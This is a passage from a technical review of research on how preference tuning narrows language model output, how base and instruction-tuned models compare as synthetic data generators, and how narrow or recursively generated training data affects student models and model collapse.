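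The names are far more common in the tuning data than in human fiction, but much less common than in the models' own stories. Of the 78,958 stories in the tuning data, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

The rising share fits the idea that preference tuning amplified a rare pattern. Going from 3.9% of stories to 88.3% requires the odds to grow about 190-fold. If the model initially used the words as often as they appear in its tuning data, a small but consistent reward advantage of 0.26 would be enough at β = 0.05.

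But the study doesn't establish that this happened. About 70% of the tuning stories with these words were in the SFT data, simply because that dataset is much larger. For the DPO pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted responses. DPO trains a model on the contrast between accepted and rejected responses, so if the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs wouldn't teach the model to prefer them. They also didn't generate stories from OLMo 3 before and after each stage, which would have shown when the words became common.

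*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes Hamilton and Mimno's work as tracing the pattern from end to end, but they leave the cause open. They found that many of the stories in the tuning data involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and speculate that tuning steers models away from these and towards the safest stories that remain. Typicality bias alone explains the names poorly, since a preference for what people usually write would hardly favour "Elara", which almost never occurs in human fiction.

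### How random choices settle

Random choices are easier to compare across training stages, because every possible answer is equally good. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied 15 such tasks, including a die roll, a digit from 0 to 9 and a prime number below 50. They tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 as base models, then after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. For each task, they began the model's answer with each of 100 phrases in turn, from a joking drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase.

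The base models' choices depended heavily on the opening phrase. A model might favour 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. After SFT, the model gave nearly the same distribution of answers whatever the phrase. That distribution closely resembled one that the base model had already produced after a particular phrase. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed distribution, by analogy with the seed from which a crystal grows.

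DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers further. Samanta and colleagues took the most common outcomes in the seed distribution, enough to cover 90% of its probability, and measured the share of probability each later model gave them. By the end of tuning, this share was about 1.43 times the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3. The later stages mostly shifted probability among outcomes that were already common after SFT. The seed distribution from one family's base model also predicted which outcomes the other family's tuned model would favor, so the pattern is not specific to one training recipe.

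Typicality bias would produce this result. If all digits are equally good answers, the ordinary optimum keeps the SFT model's proportions, but typicality bias raises them to a power above 1, which makes the common digits even more common. Chance reinforcement, as in the experiment with 1 and 2, could have the same effect, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence for seeds is weaker than the evidence for concentration. Samanta and colleagues identified each seed by searching 100 base distributions for the one closest to the SFT results, and the best of 100 candidates will often be fairly close by luck. The concentration measure failed for integers from 1 to 500, where the tuned models gave the seed's main outcomes a smaller share of their answers. For colour names and one-word metaphors about time, the researchers couldn't find a seed, so they used the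 average SFT distribution and found that the later stages still concentrated the answers on its most common outcomes.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when a prompt called for a uniform choice. For some choices, the gap between the top option and its rival exceeded 14 on the log scale. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one, and even at temperature 2 the odds would be about 1,100 to one.

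## Do base models write better synthetic data than instruction-tuned ones?

Tuning narrows a model's output, so a developer who wants more varied synthetic data might use a base model. But a base model only continues text, so to get a film review, the developer has to supply text that a review would naturally follow, such as three other reviews. Even then, the model may copy them, change the subject or write a negative review under a positive label. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) similarly says that base models often need brittle prompts and carefully engineered examples, while tuned models follow directions better but vary less.

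### Six datasets from three examples each

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, compared the two kinds of generator directly. They used the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1, mainly with 70 billion parameters, and showed each only three real examples of the data they wanted. The models generated 500 or 1,000 items for each of six tasks:

- GSM8K: school mathematics problems with worked solutions
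- LiveCodeBench: questions about what output a described algorithm should give
- HotpotQA: general-knowledge questions about supplied documents
- PubMedQA: questions about medical abstracts, with the answer yes, no or maybe
- Enron: emails, either spam or legitimate
- Newsgroups: messages from 20 online discussion groups

For four of these tasks, the researchers compared diversity using mean pairwise cosine similarity, where a lower score means more variety. They left out HotpotQA and PubMedQA because their prompts contained different documents, which makes the scores noisy. The table also shows the indistinguishability rate, which measures how real each item looks.

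| Task | Similarity: base | Similarity: tuned | Indistinguishability: base | Indistinguishability: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.313 | 0.421 | 44% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.468 | 0.389 | 57% | 49% |
| Enron | 0.350 | 0.450 | 74.5% | 85% |
| Newsgroups | 0.162 | 0.256 | 78% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | – | – | 77% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | – | – | 31% | 73% |

The base model's items were more varied on three of the four tasks. Temperature can't explain this, because the researchers sampled the base model at 0.7 and the tuned model at 1.0, the highest setting at which its output stayed coherent.

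LiveCodeBench was the exception. Zhu and colleagues read the output and found that the base model was repeating phrases from the three examples in its prompt. Evidently a base model can lose variety too, though for a different reason.

### Prompts that ask for variety

A developer might get the same variety from a tuned model with a better prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested four prompting methods. They used GPT-4o because the Llama models often strayed from the task when given such prompts. This table shows mean similarity for two tasks.

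| Generator and prompt | Enron | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same prompt each time | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, answering as a different persona | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o, asked to differ from its earlier items | 0.511 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o, writing several items in one response | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o, shown different examples each time | 0.511 | 0.463 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base, same prompt each time | 0.350 | 0.313 |

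Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting can't close the gap, but writing several items in one response closed 94% of it for emails and 70% for mathematics. Personas closed all of it for mathematics, although the researchers found that the problems differed mostly in their background details, not their mathematical content. Most of the methods fell well short, and two made one dataset less varied than the plain prompt did. The comparison also involves models from two developers, so some of the gap may not come from tuning.

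### Why tuned text can look more real

Zhu and colleagues mixed one generated item with three real ones and asked a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, to find the generated one. The indistinguishability rate is the percentage of attempts in which it picked a real item instead. The tuned model scored higher on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, LiveCodeBench, copying real phrases raised the base model's score.

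A judge that guessed at random would be wrong 75% of the time. On HotpotQA, the judge was wrong 90% of the time with the tuned model, so it mistook a real item for the generated one more often than random guessing would. Zhu and colleagues explain that real data contain unusual items, which a judge looking for flaws can mistake for synthetic ones. A generator that always writes the most common kind of text will rarely produce items that stand out.

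Suppose 60% of real film reviews are conventional and 40% are odd in some way, and the judge always picks an odd review if it sees one. If there are several odd reviews or none, it chooses at random among the candidates. A generator that writes only conventional reviews escapes detection whenever at least one of the three real reviews is odd, and three times in four when none is. Its indistinguishability rate is

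$$(1 - 0.6^3) + 0.6^3 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.95$$

A generator that matched the real mix exactly would score only 75%, because its reviews would be interchangeable with the real ones. The first generator scores higher because it leaves out 40% of what people write.

If 75% is the ideal score, the base model came closer than the tuned model on four of the six tasks, including Enron (74.5% against 85%) and HotpotQA (77% against 90%). The tuned model was closer on GSM8K and much closer on PubMedQA. However, a score near 75% doesn't prove that a synthetic dataset matches real data. In the film review example, a generator that wrote conventional reviews 79% of the time and obvious gibberish the rest of the time would also score 75%.

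Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, raise the same objection to a reported pass of the Turing test. Judges compared a person's responses with a GPT model's, and in one case took the model for the human 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges could evidently tell the two apart but mislabeled them. If a judge considers some responses more human than others, a model can win by always giving the most human-looking one, while real people vary and score lower. Kang and colleagues recommend training a classifier on whole sets of real and generated responses, because it would detect the generated set by its lack of variety.

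### Base drafts and tuned revisions

BARE, short for Base-Refine, uses each kind of model for what it does better. The base model writes drafts from the three examples, and a tuned model then revises each draft separately, with instructions to correct errors and match the style of the examples while keeping the theme. In one case, the base model wrote a problem about 45 students and a bus that holds 23. Its solution was to rent one bus and send the other 22 students in the school's van, which the problem didn't mention. The tuned model added that the school had no other vehicle and corrected the answer to two buses.

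Revision hardly affected diversity. Mean similarity for the mathematics problems was 0.313 before revision and 0.305 after, and the indistinguishability rate rose from 44% to 54%. But the similarity score might not detect a shared style that the tuned model introduced.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a student model on each dataset and tested it on real data. For the question-answering tasks, the student was a tuned Llama model, with 1 billion parameters for GSM8K and 8 billion for the others. For Enron and Newsgroups, it was a small BERT classifier. The figures below are for drafts from the 70-billion-parameter models. They are percentages of correct answers, except for Enron, where they are F1 scores (a measure of classification performance, here out of 100).

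| Task | Student before training | Tuned only | Base only | BARE, Llama revising | BARE, GPT-4o revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.8 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18.6 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 33 | 55 | 53 | 54 | 56 |
| PubMedQA | 53 | 73 | 73 | 79 | 63 |
| Newsgroups | – | 30 | 29 | 49 | 47 |
| Enron | – | 84.8 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 84.6 |

Combining the models helped most on Newsgroups and GSM8K. On GSM8K, tuned-only data left the student model worse than before training, and base-only data barely helped. Using BARE with GPT-4o as the reviser roughly doubled the score from tuned-only data. It also beat the 26.6% from training on 1,000 real problems.

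The improvement may be less than a doubling. The latest version of the paper, from May 2025, gives 17.8% for tuned-only data in its main results but 22.4% for the same generator in a follow-up table. With the second figure, the improvement is 60% instead of 101%, and base-only data no longer beats tuned-only data.

The comparison also changes both the model that writes the drafts and the model that revises them. When Llama Instruct also wrote the drafts in the follow-up experiment, the student scored 25.4% with Llama revising and 30.8% with GPT-4o revising. Using the base model's drafts instead raised these scores by 4.4 and 5.0 points, whereas GPT-4o's revision of the tuned drafts had added at least 8.4. More of the gain came from revision than from the base model. With 500 test problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the benefit of base drafts is plausible but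 not firmly established.

Revision may also explain why synthetic problems beat real ones. In the bus example, the revised solution explains each step more fully than the draft. If that is typical, the student may have gained as much from clearer solutions as from more varied problems.

Zhu and colleagues' tables allow 11 direct comparisons between base-only and tuned-only data, across all six tasks and both generator sizes. The base model wins five, the tuned model wins five, and one is a tie. Four of the base model's five wins are with the 8-billion-parameter generators. BARE beats tuned-only data in eight of the 11 comparisons when a Llama model of the same size revises the drafts, and its three losses are all with the larger generators. The small differences on HotpotQA and PubMedQA mean little because those tests had only 100 questions each.

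Using a stronger model to revise drafts doesn't guarantee better data. On PubMedQA, the large base model's drafts gave 73% unrevised, 79% after revision by Llama, and 63% after revision by GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can be good at writing data without being good at improving it.

The prompting methods also gave mixed results for students. On GSM8K, students trained on data from GPT-4o alone scored 22% with the plain prompt, 17% when each item had to differ from earlier ones, 24% with personas and 25% with several items per response. They scored 33% with BARE, in which GPT-4o revised drafts from the 8-billion-parameter base model. The persona problems were about as varied as the base model's by cosine similarity, so this measure was a poor predictor of their value for training. On PubMedQA, a chart shows this version of BARE at 79%, compared with 71% for the plain prompt,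 but the detailed results list it at 72%.

### Film reviews with obvious opinions

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVEC*, studied synthetic data as a way to share private text. They first compared real IMDb film reviews with reviews written by the base and instruction-tuned (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model's reviews had far fewer distinct three-word openings than the real ones, and the share of new openings fell quickly as it wrote more. A language model used as a judge rated the tuned model's writing higher than the real reviews. A classifier trained on real reviews correctly identified the sentiment of about 91% of real reviews and almost all of the tuned model's.

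High scores for quality and label accuracy can thus be signs of poor conformity. Real reviewers often mix praise with criticism, and their writing is less polished. The researchers include sample reviews in the style of Yelp, a site for rating businesses. In one from the tuned model, the customer complains about a filthy car workshop from start to finish and wants to give it no stars. In one from the base model, the customer recommends a restaurant but objects to its greasy $27 steak.

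Banayeeanzade and colleagues also gave both models the same prompt with two example reviews. The base model's reviews had a MAUVE score of 28.6 out of 100, compared with 0.8 for the tuned model's. But classifiers trained on each model's reviews had similar accuracy on real reviews, at 86.3% for the base model and 84.4% for the tuned one.

The full method, EPSVec, narrows the gap between generated and real text by steering the model. It averages the difference between the model's internal activity on real reviews and on generated ones, adds noise to protect individual reviewers, and shifts the model's activity in the resulting direction as it writes. The next table compares several sets of IMDb reviews, including one from InvisibleInk, another privacy method that uses a tuned model.

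| Reviews | MAUVE | Labels matched by a classifier trained on real reviews | Accuracy of a student on real reviews | Judged quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.3 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 6.7 |
| Base model, two real reviews in the prompt | 61.3 | 81.2% | 87.4% | 5.6 |
| Base model, steered | 72.3 | 86.9% | 84.3% | 6.2 |
| Tuned model, steered | 8.4 | 96.2% | 86.9% | 5.2 |
| Tuned model, InvisibleInk | 0.4 | 99.5% | 78.7% | 9.3 |

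The steered base model came much closer to the real distribution than the steered tuned model, but its data produced a slightly worse student. The same happened with biology abstracts (86.0% against 86.4%) and reviews of research papers (66.4% against 67.6%). The base model's data produced the better student only on Yelp (83.8% against 75.8%). A sentiment classifier only has to learn what separates positive from negative reviews, and clear examples can teach much of that even if few real reviews are as clear.

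Wrong labels might also make the base model's data less useful. The classifier agreed with the labels of the base model's reviews less often than with those of real reviews. If the base model's reviews were only as ambiguous as real ones, agreement should have been about 91%. The shortfall suggests that some of the base model's reviews don't express the intended sentiment, though unusual wording could also confuse the classifier.

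The MAUVE scores are useful for ranking these sets but are a poor measure of how much the sets differ. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set the scaling constant c to 5, and their tests show that the score depends heavily on c. With c at 0.9, a value from earlier work, their method would score close to the maximum.

### Fault reports for telephone networks

In a technical field, many of a base model's drafts may be unusable. In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) generated questions and answers about repairing mobile networks for Ericsson, a telecommunications equipment maker. Each question was about a power failure or alarm, and the answer had to explain the repair step by step. The generators received relevant passages from technical documents and three of 50 expert-checked examples.

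The researchers compared a base model (Qwen3-14B-Base), a tuned model (Qwen3-8B) and a hybrid in which the tuned model rewrote the base model's drafts. An automatic filter then kept only pairs that were relevant, supported by the documents, answerable and accurate in their technical terminology. They repeated the comparison on TeleQuAD, a dataset based on telecommunications standards.

| Dataset and measure | Base only | Tuned only | Hybrid |
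|---|---|---|---|
| Network faults: usable pairs | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Network faults: similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Network faults: indistinguishability rate | 69% | 86% | 75% |
| TeleQuAD: usable pairs | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |
| TeleQuAD: similarity of questions | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| TeleQuAD: indistinguishability rate | 67% | 88% | 74% |

For network faults, only 13 of the base model's 386 pairs passed the filter. At each model's pass rate, 1,000 usable pairs would take about 29,700 attempts with the base model, 3,000 with the hybrid and 1,300 with the tuned model. Shi and colleagues recommend the tuned model when a developer wants the largest usable dataset for the least computing, and the hybrid when coverage matters more. On TeleQuAD, the hybrid had the highest yield and was as varied as the base model.

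The hybrid's indistinguishability rates of 75% and 74% are close to a perfect generator's score, but they are weak evidence of conformity. For network faults, language models had drafted the answers in the "real" examples before experts corrected them, so these examples were not ordinary human writing. The filter also relied on Qwen3-8B, which had written the tuned-only pairs and revised the hybrid ones, so the filter may have favoured that model's style. Shi and colleagues trained no student models on the data, so the study doesn't show whether the hybrid's extra variety made up for its lower yield for network faults.

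### Simulated users

Base models have a clearer advantage when the data should sound like ordinary people. Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, usually played by a tuned model. Because a tuned model is trained to be a helpful assistant, it is less suited to imitating the many real users who are vague or drift off the subject.

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of conversations. Given the start of a real conversation, each model wrote the person's next message. On Reddit discussions and two sets of chatbot conversations, the base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. As in other comparisons, the task favoured base models because it involved continuing a text, and the tuned models had only a brief instruction to act as the user.

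The difference showed in a travel-planning task where each user had a private list of wishes. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, the person and the base model both returned the greeting. The tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating. Users simulated by tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this gap comes from the counting method, which recognised wishes more easily when a model repeated the wording on its list.

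A stronger instruction-tuned model doesn't necessarily simulate users better. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model was worse at predicting real users' messages than a 1-billion-parameter version. The larger model was also a worse starting point for training a dedicated user simulator. After training, its perplexity on users' messages was 27.25, against 18.45 for the smaller one.

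Text from base models still sometimes goes off topic or stops reflecting what the user wanted. To address this, Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model. As in BARE, a base model writes several candidate messages, but the tuned model only chooses among them and can't edit them. The tandem model's MAUVE scores were almost as high as the base models'. The researchers also labelled each message by its function, such as giving information or making a request, and compared how often each three-message sequence of functions occurred in generated and real conversations. The difference from real conversations was 0.28 for the tandem model, about 0.33 for three base models and 0.32 to 0.39 for their tuned versions, where 0 means identical distributions.

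Choosing among drafts preserves a person's way of writing, including typos. Rewriting can fix a flawed draft but may add the tuned model's style. Choosing therefore suits simulated conversation, where the data should also reproduce exact wording. It would be less useful for the telephone-network questions, where 97% of the base model's drafts failed the filter.

### Choosing a generator

Tuned models are the safer choice when every item needs a correct answer and nobody can check them all. Zhu and colleagues repeated two of their tests with ten times as much data (10,000 items from the 8-billion-parameter generators) and half as many epochs of training. On PubMedQA, the student scored 53% before training, 51.2% with base-only data, 64.5% with tuned-only data and 65.8% with BARE. The extra data evidently didn't make up for the base model's faults on these medical questions. On LiveCodeBench,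 base-only data did a little better than tuned-only data, at 19.2% against 18.1%, but BARE reached 23.3%.

Tuned models also follow strict formats better, since a prompt can state the rules. A base model has to infer them from examples, so the choice of examples matters a lot. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write reviews from two synthetic examples. When they chose examples that closely resembled real reviews, student models trained on the output averaged 86.3% accuracy. Without that selection, the average fell to 73.9% and varied widely between runs. Tuned models can fail at this too. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model strayed so far from the task on GSM8K that they reported no result for it, while the base model of the same size completed the task.

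The base model's advantage in coverage shrinks as a developer gets more real examples. Zhu and colleagues varied the number available for GSM8K from 3 to 3,000 and drew three at random for each prompt. As the number grew, the student's accuracy rose from 17.8% to a peak of 35.6% with tuned-only data, and from 29.8% to a peak of 36.8% with BARE. The two methods converged at around 100 examples, so a tuned model may cover a subject well enough if its prompts draw on a modest collection of real data. Each run produced only 1,000 problems, though, and a larger dataset might need more real examples.

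When realism matters most, as with simulated users or a substitute for private reviews, the evidence favours base models, preferably with a tuned model to discard bad drafts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a tuned model to discard low-quality reviews, and the MAUVE score for their steered base model rose from 69.4 to 72.3. That increase is within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that light filtering made the set less realistic. A stricter filter could make it less realistic by removing the clumsy reviews that real people write.

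A developer who has plenty of real text can largely avoid choosing between base and instruction-tuned models by asking a model to rewrite each document instead of inventing new ones. *Generative Data Refinement* used this approach to remove toxic content from a real dataset. The rewritten set was slightly more diverse than the original and much more diverse than conversations that a model had invented. A model's general ability may also matter less when it rewrites text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) had four models rephrase text with the same prompt and trained a new model on each result. The rephrasers' benchmark scores ranged from 59.6% to 66.6%, but the models trained on their text differed by less than one percentage point, and the weakest rephraser produced the best data.

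## What happens to a model trained on narrow synthetic data?

Narrow training data matters only if it makes the student worse. BARE's more varied drafts usually produced better students, but revising the drafts changed their quality as well as their variety. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers need datasets that differ in little else. It also matters whether a student learns once from a generator or each model in a chain writes the training data for the next, because small losses can add up along the chain.

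### Many problems from few originals

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, begin with the Wasserstein distance W. This is the lowest average cost of moving the generated texts' embeddings until they match those of a reference set, where longer moves cost more. They split this cost in two. Let N be the average distance from each generated text to the nearest reference text, however many texts end up in the same place. The rest, W − N, is the extra cost of spreading the texts out in the right proportions. Dividing by κ, the average distance between two reference texts, gives

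$$\text{Fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{Diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

Both scores compare generated texts with a reference set, so they measure different aspects of conformity, even though the second is called diversity. For the three film-review generators, suppose the distance between any two kinds of review is 1. Generator A, which writes only positive reviews, scores 1 for fidelity and 0.26 for diversity. Generator B, which writes equal shares of each kind, scores 1 for fidelity and 0.62 for diversity. Generator C, which writes some off-topic texts, scores 0.84 for fidelity and 1 for diversity. Unlike precision and recall, this diversity score detects generator B's wrong proportions.

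Wang and colleagues then made seven versions of GSM8K, whose training set has about 7,400 school mathematics problems. For each version, GPT-4.1 rewrote a small share of the original problems many times. At the narrowest setting, 0.1% of the originals had 999 variants each, and at the broadest, 10% had nine each. All seven sets were about the same size, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions.

A Llama 3.2 base model with 1 billion parameters was trained on each set and then tested on the real GSM8K. Its accuracy correlated strongly with the diversity score (0.97). Its correlation with fidelity was −0.67, which was not statistically significant.

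This is strong evidence that narrow data can harm a student, because the generator, the solver and the number of problems stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the score, because any measure that rose with the number of originals would have tracked accuracy across these seven sets. We can also conclude little from the lack of a link between fidelity and accuracy, since the researchers designed the sets to have similar fidelity.

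An eighth set contained one new variant of every original problem. Student models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters both did better when trained on this set than on the human-written originals. GPT-5.2's solutions may explain part of the advantage, but an instruction-tuned model can evidently write good training data when its prompts are varied.

### Diversity during pretraining

In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus various synthetic sets. To measure diversity, they had a language model sort ten random texts into clusters, divided the number of clusters by the number of texts per cluster, and averaged the result over 5,000 draws. Ten texts sorted into five pairs score 5/2 = 2.5, while two groups of five score 2/5 = 0.4.

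Models pretrained on datasets with higher diversity scores did better on eight benchmarks of common sense, science and reading. The effect was stronger after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data. As diversity rose, the smaller model's accuracy levelled off after pretraining but kept improving after fine-tuning. Narrow pretraining data may therefore do harm that appears only after fine-tuning.

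Diversity was not the only difference in some of these comparisons. Texts by GPT-4o were more varied than texts by GPT-3.5 and produced better models, but GPT-4o is also the more capable model. Varying the number of topics isolates the effect of diversity better. Texts on 300,000 topics were more varied than texts on 100,000, and models trained on the more varied texts did better. Generating more texts per topic helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed.

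Repetition complicates even this test, because the researchers weighted every set to count as 4.5 billion tokens. The smallest set contained only 0.58 billion, so the models saw its texts far more often than those in the larger sets. But repetition can't explain why 30 texts per topic were no better than 20, because the set with 30 needed less repetition. The extra ten texts per topic were probably redundant.

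Chen and colleagues also varied the synthetic share of the training mix, raising it by repeating the same 12.9 billion synthetic tokens. Accuracy rose until the mix had 20 billion synthetic tokens, counting repeats, and 34 billion real ones. It fell sharply once synthetic tokens outnumbered real ones, but the repetition may also have contributed to this fall.

### When more diversity did not help

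Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, conclude that moderately diverse generated data can help when real data are scarce, but highly diverse data do harm. This seems to contradict the results for mathematics and pretraining.

Their tasks were answering questions about long stories and completing five-sentence stories. For each task, they built seven generated datasets of increasing diversity. They reduced diversity in the question sets by replacing questions with paraphrases of others, and in the story sets by using fewer topics. They then fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured the models' loss on real test data.

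When student models were trained on generated data alone, more diversity lowered the loss on both tasks, which is consistent with the other studies. But real data always worked better, even for stories, where generated sets could be more diverse than the real one. The KL divergence from the real data was about 0.01 for the questions but 2.5 to 3.0 for the stories, and it was largest for the most diverse story set, whose stories varied in ways that real ones do not.

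Zhu and colleagues added generated examples to about 2,000 real ones. For stories, performance declined as the share of generated examples grew. For questions, the generated examples generally lowered the loss, but the 1-billion-parameter model got worse once they made up about 80% of the data.

A simple calculation shows why the same generated data can help in one case and hurt in another. Suppose a student should learn that 60% of film reviews are mixed. The developer has n real reviews and unlimited generated ones, in which the share of mixed reviews is wrong by b. The share in a real sample has a variance of v = 0.6 × 0.4/n. The weight on generated data that gives the smallest expected squared error is

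$$w = \frac{v}{v + b^2}$$

Generated data help most when real data are scarce and the generator is close to the target. With 20 real reviews and a generator whose error is 5 percentage points, the best mix is 83% generated. With generator B, whose error is 27 points, that share falls to 14%. With 2,000 real reviews, the best mix is just 5% generated, even with the better generator.

The studies also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues tested how well a student predicts real text, so a difference in style lowers the student's score. Wang and colleagues counted correct answers and used a synthetic reference set, which removed most of the effect of style from their scores.

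The claim that high diversity is harmful in itself has less support. The story sets were both diverse and far from the real data, so either property could explain the harm. For questions, even the most diverse generated set was less diverse than the real one. However, less diverse questions helped more when added to scarce real data. In another test, which varied the amount of data, more diversity also raised the 124-million-parameter model's loss on questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small model struggles to fit varied examples about long texts.

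### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

The training data a student model needs also depends on where people will use the model. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude that quality mainly improves results on test data similar to the training data, while diversity mainly improves results on unfamiliar data. They add that more complex examples can help with both, up to a point.

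In one project, researchers trained models on more than 1,600 types of instruction and tested them on types they had not seen. Adding more types helped, but going beyond 64 examples per type made little or no difference. In another project, more diverse training data did not raise the average score on a familiar test but did improve answers to the hardest questions.

A set built from seven or so originals leaves out most of the kinds of problem in GSM8K, which would explain why diversity mattered there even though the test was familiar. This fits the finding by Havrilla and colleagues that diversity helps with familiar data up to a point.

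### Data from several models

A developer can add variety by using more than one generator. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with human-written responses. They replaced those responses with ones from either a single Llama 3.1 model or four similar-sized models from different developers. They then used each version to further train tuned Llama 3.1 models.

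The table shows the students' average perplexity on human responses they had not seen. A lower value means the model predicts human text better. The 8-billion-parameter student learned from small generators and the 70-billion-parameter student from medium-sized ones.

| Source of the training responses | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One Llama model | 11.04 | 5.86 |
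| Four models | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| People | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Training on responses from one model made the small student worse at predicting human text and left the larger student's performance about the same. Training on responses from four models improved both. The small student improved 36% as much as it did with human responses, and the larger one improved 67% as much.

In the one-model rows, each student learned from its own output, so the benefit could come from using a different model as the teacher rather than from using several. A further test makes this less likely. When the 70-billion-parameter student learned from the larger 405-billion-parameter Llama model, its perplexity was 5.71, compared with 4.86 when it learned from a mix of four large models. But the two Llama models share a developer and much of their style, so a single teacher from another family would be a better comparison.

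Mixing sources also preserved the variety of wording within each response. On a scale where 100 means no repetition, the small student scored 75.1 before training, 73.1 after learning from one model and 75.5 after learning from four. But its wording varied no more across responses with four sources than with one. Semantic diversity did not change significantly in any condition.

Using several models therefore only partly helps. They can offset one another's stylistic biases, but they can't supply what they all leave out, and different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions.

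### How rare cases vanish over many rounds

When models learn repeatedly from each other's output, rare kinds of text can disappear even if every model learns perfectly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made this process widely known as model collapse. Its main cause is that every dataset is finite. If a kind of text has frequency q and each round draws M texts, the chance that none of them is of that kind is

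$$(1-q)^M$$

Suppose 1% of film reviews take the form of a letter to the director. Each round, a model writes 100 reviews, and the next model copies their proportions exactly. The chance that the first 100 contain no such letter is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. If that happens, no later model can produce one. If the first 100 do contain some letters, their share may rise to 2% or 3%, but it may still fall to zero in a later round. The chance that no letters remain is 53% after two rounds, 62% after three and 84% after ten.

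With 10,000 reviews per round, these letters would stay in the data for a very long time. A kind of review that made up only 0.01% of the total would then be as likely to disappear as the letters were before.

If the process continues long enough, a single kind of text remains. Shumailov and colleagues call this late collapse, as distinct from early collapse, in which the model loses only rare cases. Late collapse is much slower. With M reviews per round, the chance that two random reviews differ in kind is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/M each round, so it takes 69 rounds to halve with only 100 reviews per round.

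In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on continuations generated by the previous one. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. The researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for highly likely text rather than drawing it at random, so finite sampling was not the only cause.

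In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran six rounds of training with a 350-million-parameter model on news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Most of their measures of diversity fell. The table shows three of these measures for stories, and higher values mean more variety.

| Stories by | Distinct-3 | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of meaning |
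|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| First model | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Sixth model | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

The first model had learned its task from human stories alone, so more than four-fifths of the fall in Distinct-3 came before any model was trained on synthetic stories. Most of the loss of variety in sentence structure came later, and variety of meaning hardly changed.

The sampling settings probably made the later losses worse. Guo and colleagues generated the stories at temperature 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and the next model learned from those stories. If three one-token answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, six rounds of sampling and training at this temperature would change them to 98.7%, 1.3% and 0.04%, even with unlimited data and perfect learning.

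Removing the 20% of synthetic stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English sped up the decline, presumably because the classifier was more likely to reject unusual sentences. Adding fresh human stories, about a fifth of each round's data, helped only a little.

### Keeping the real data

These experiments discarded most or all of the earlier data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead studied what happens when each new synthetic set is added to the original data and all earlier synthetic sets.

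They analysed a chain of simple linear models, each fitted to data from the last. If new data replace the old, every round adds a random error of the same size, so the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the newest set is only 1/i of the total in round i. Its error moves the model only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum can never exceed a fixed limit:

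$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

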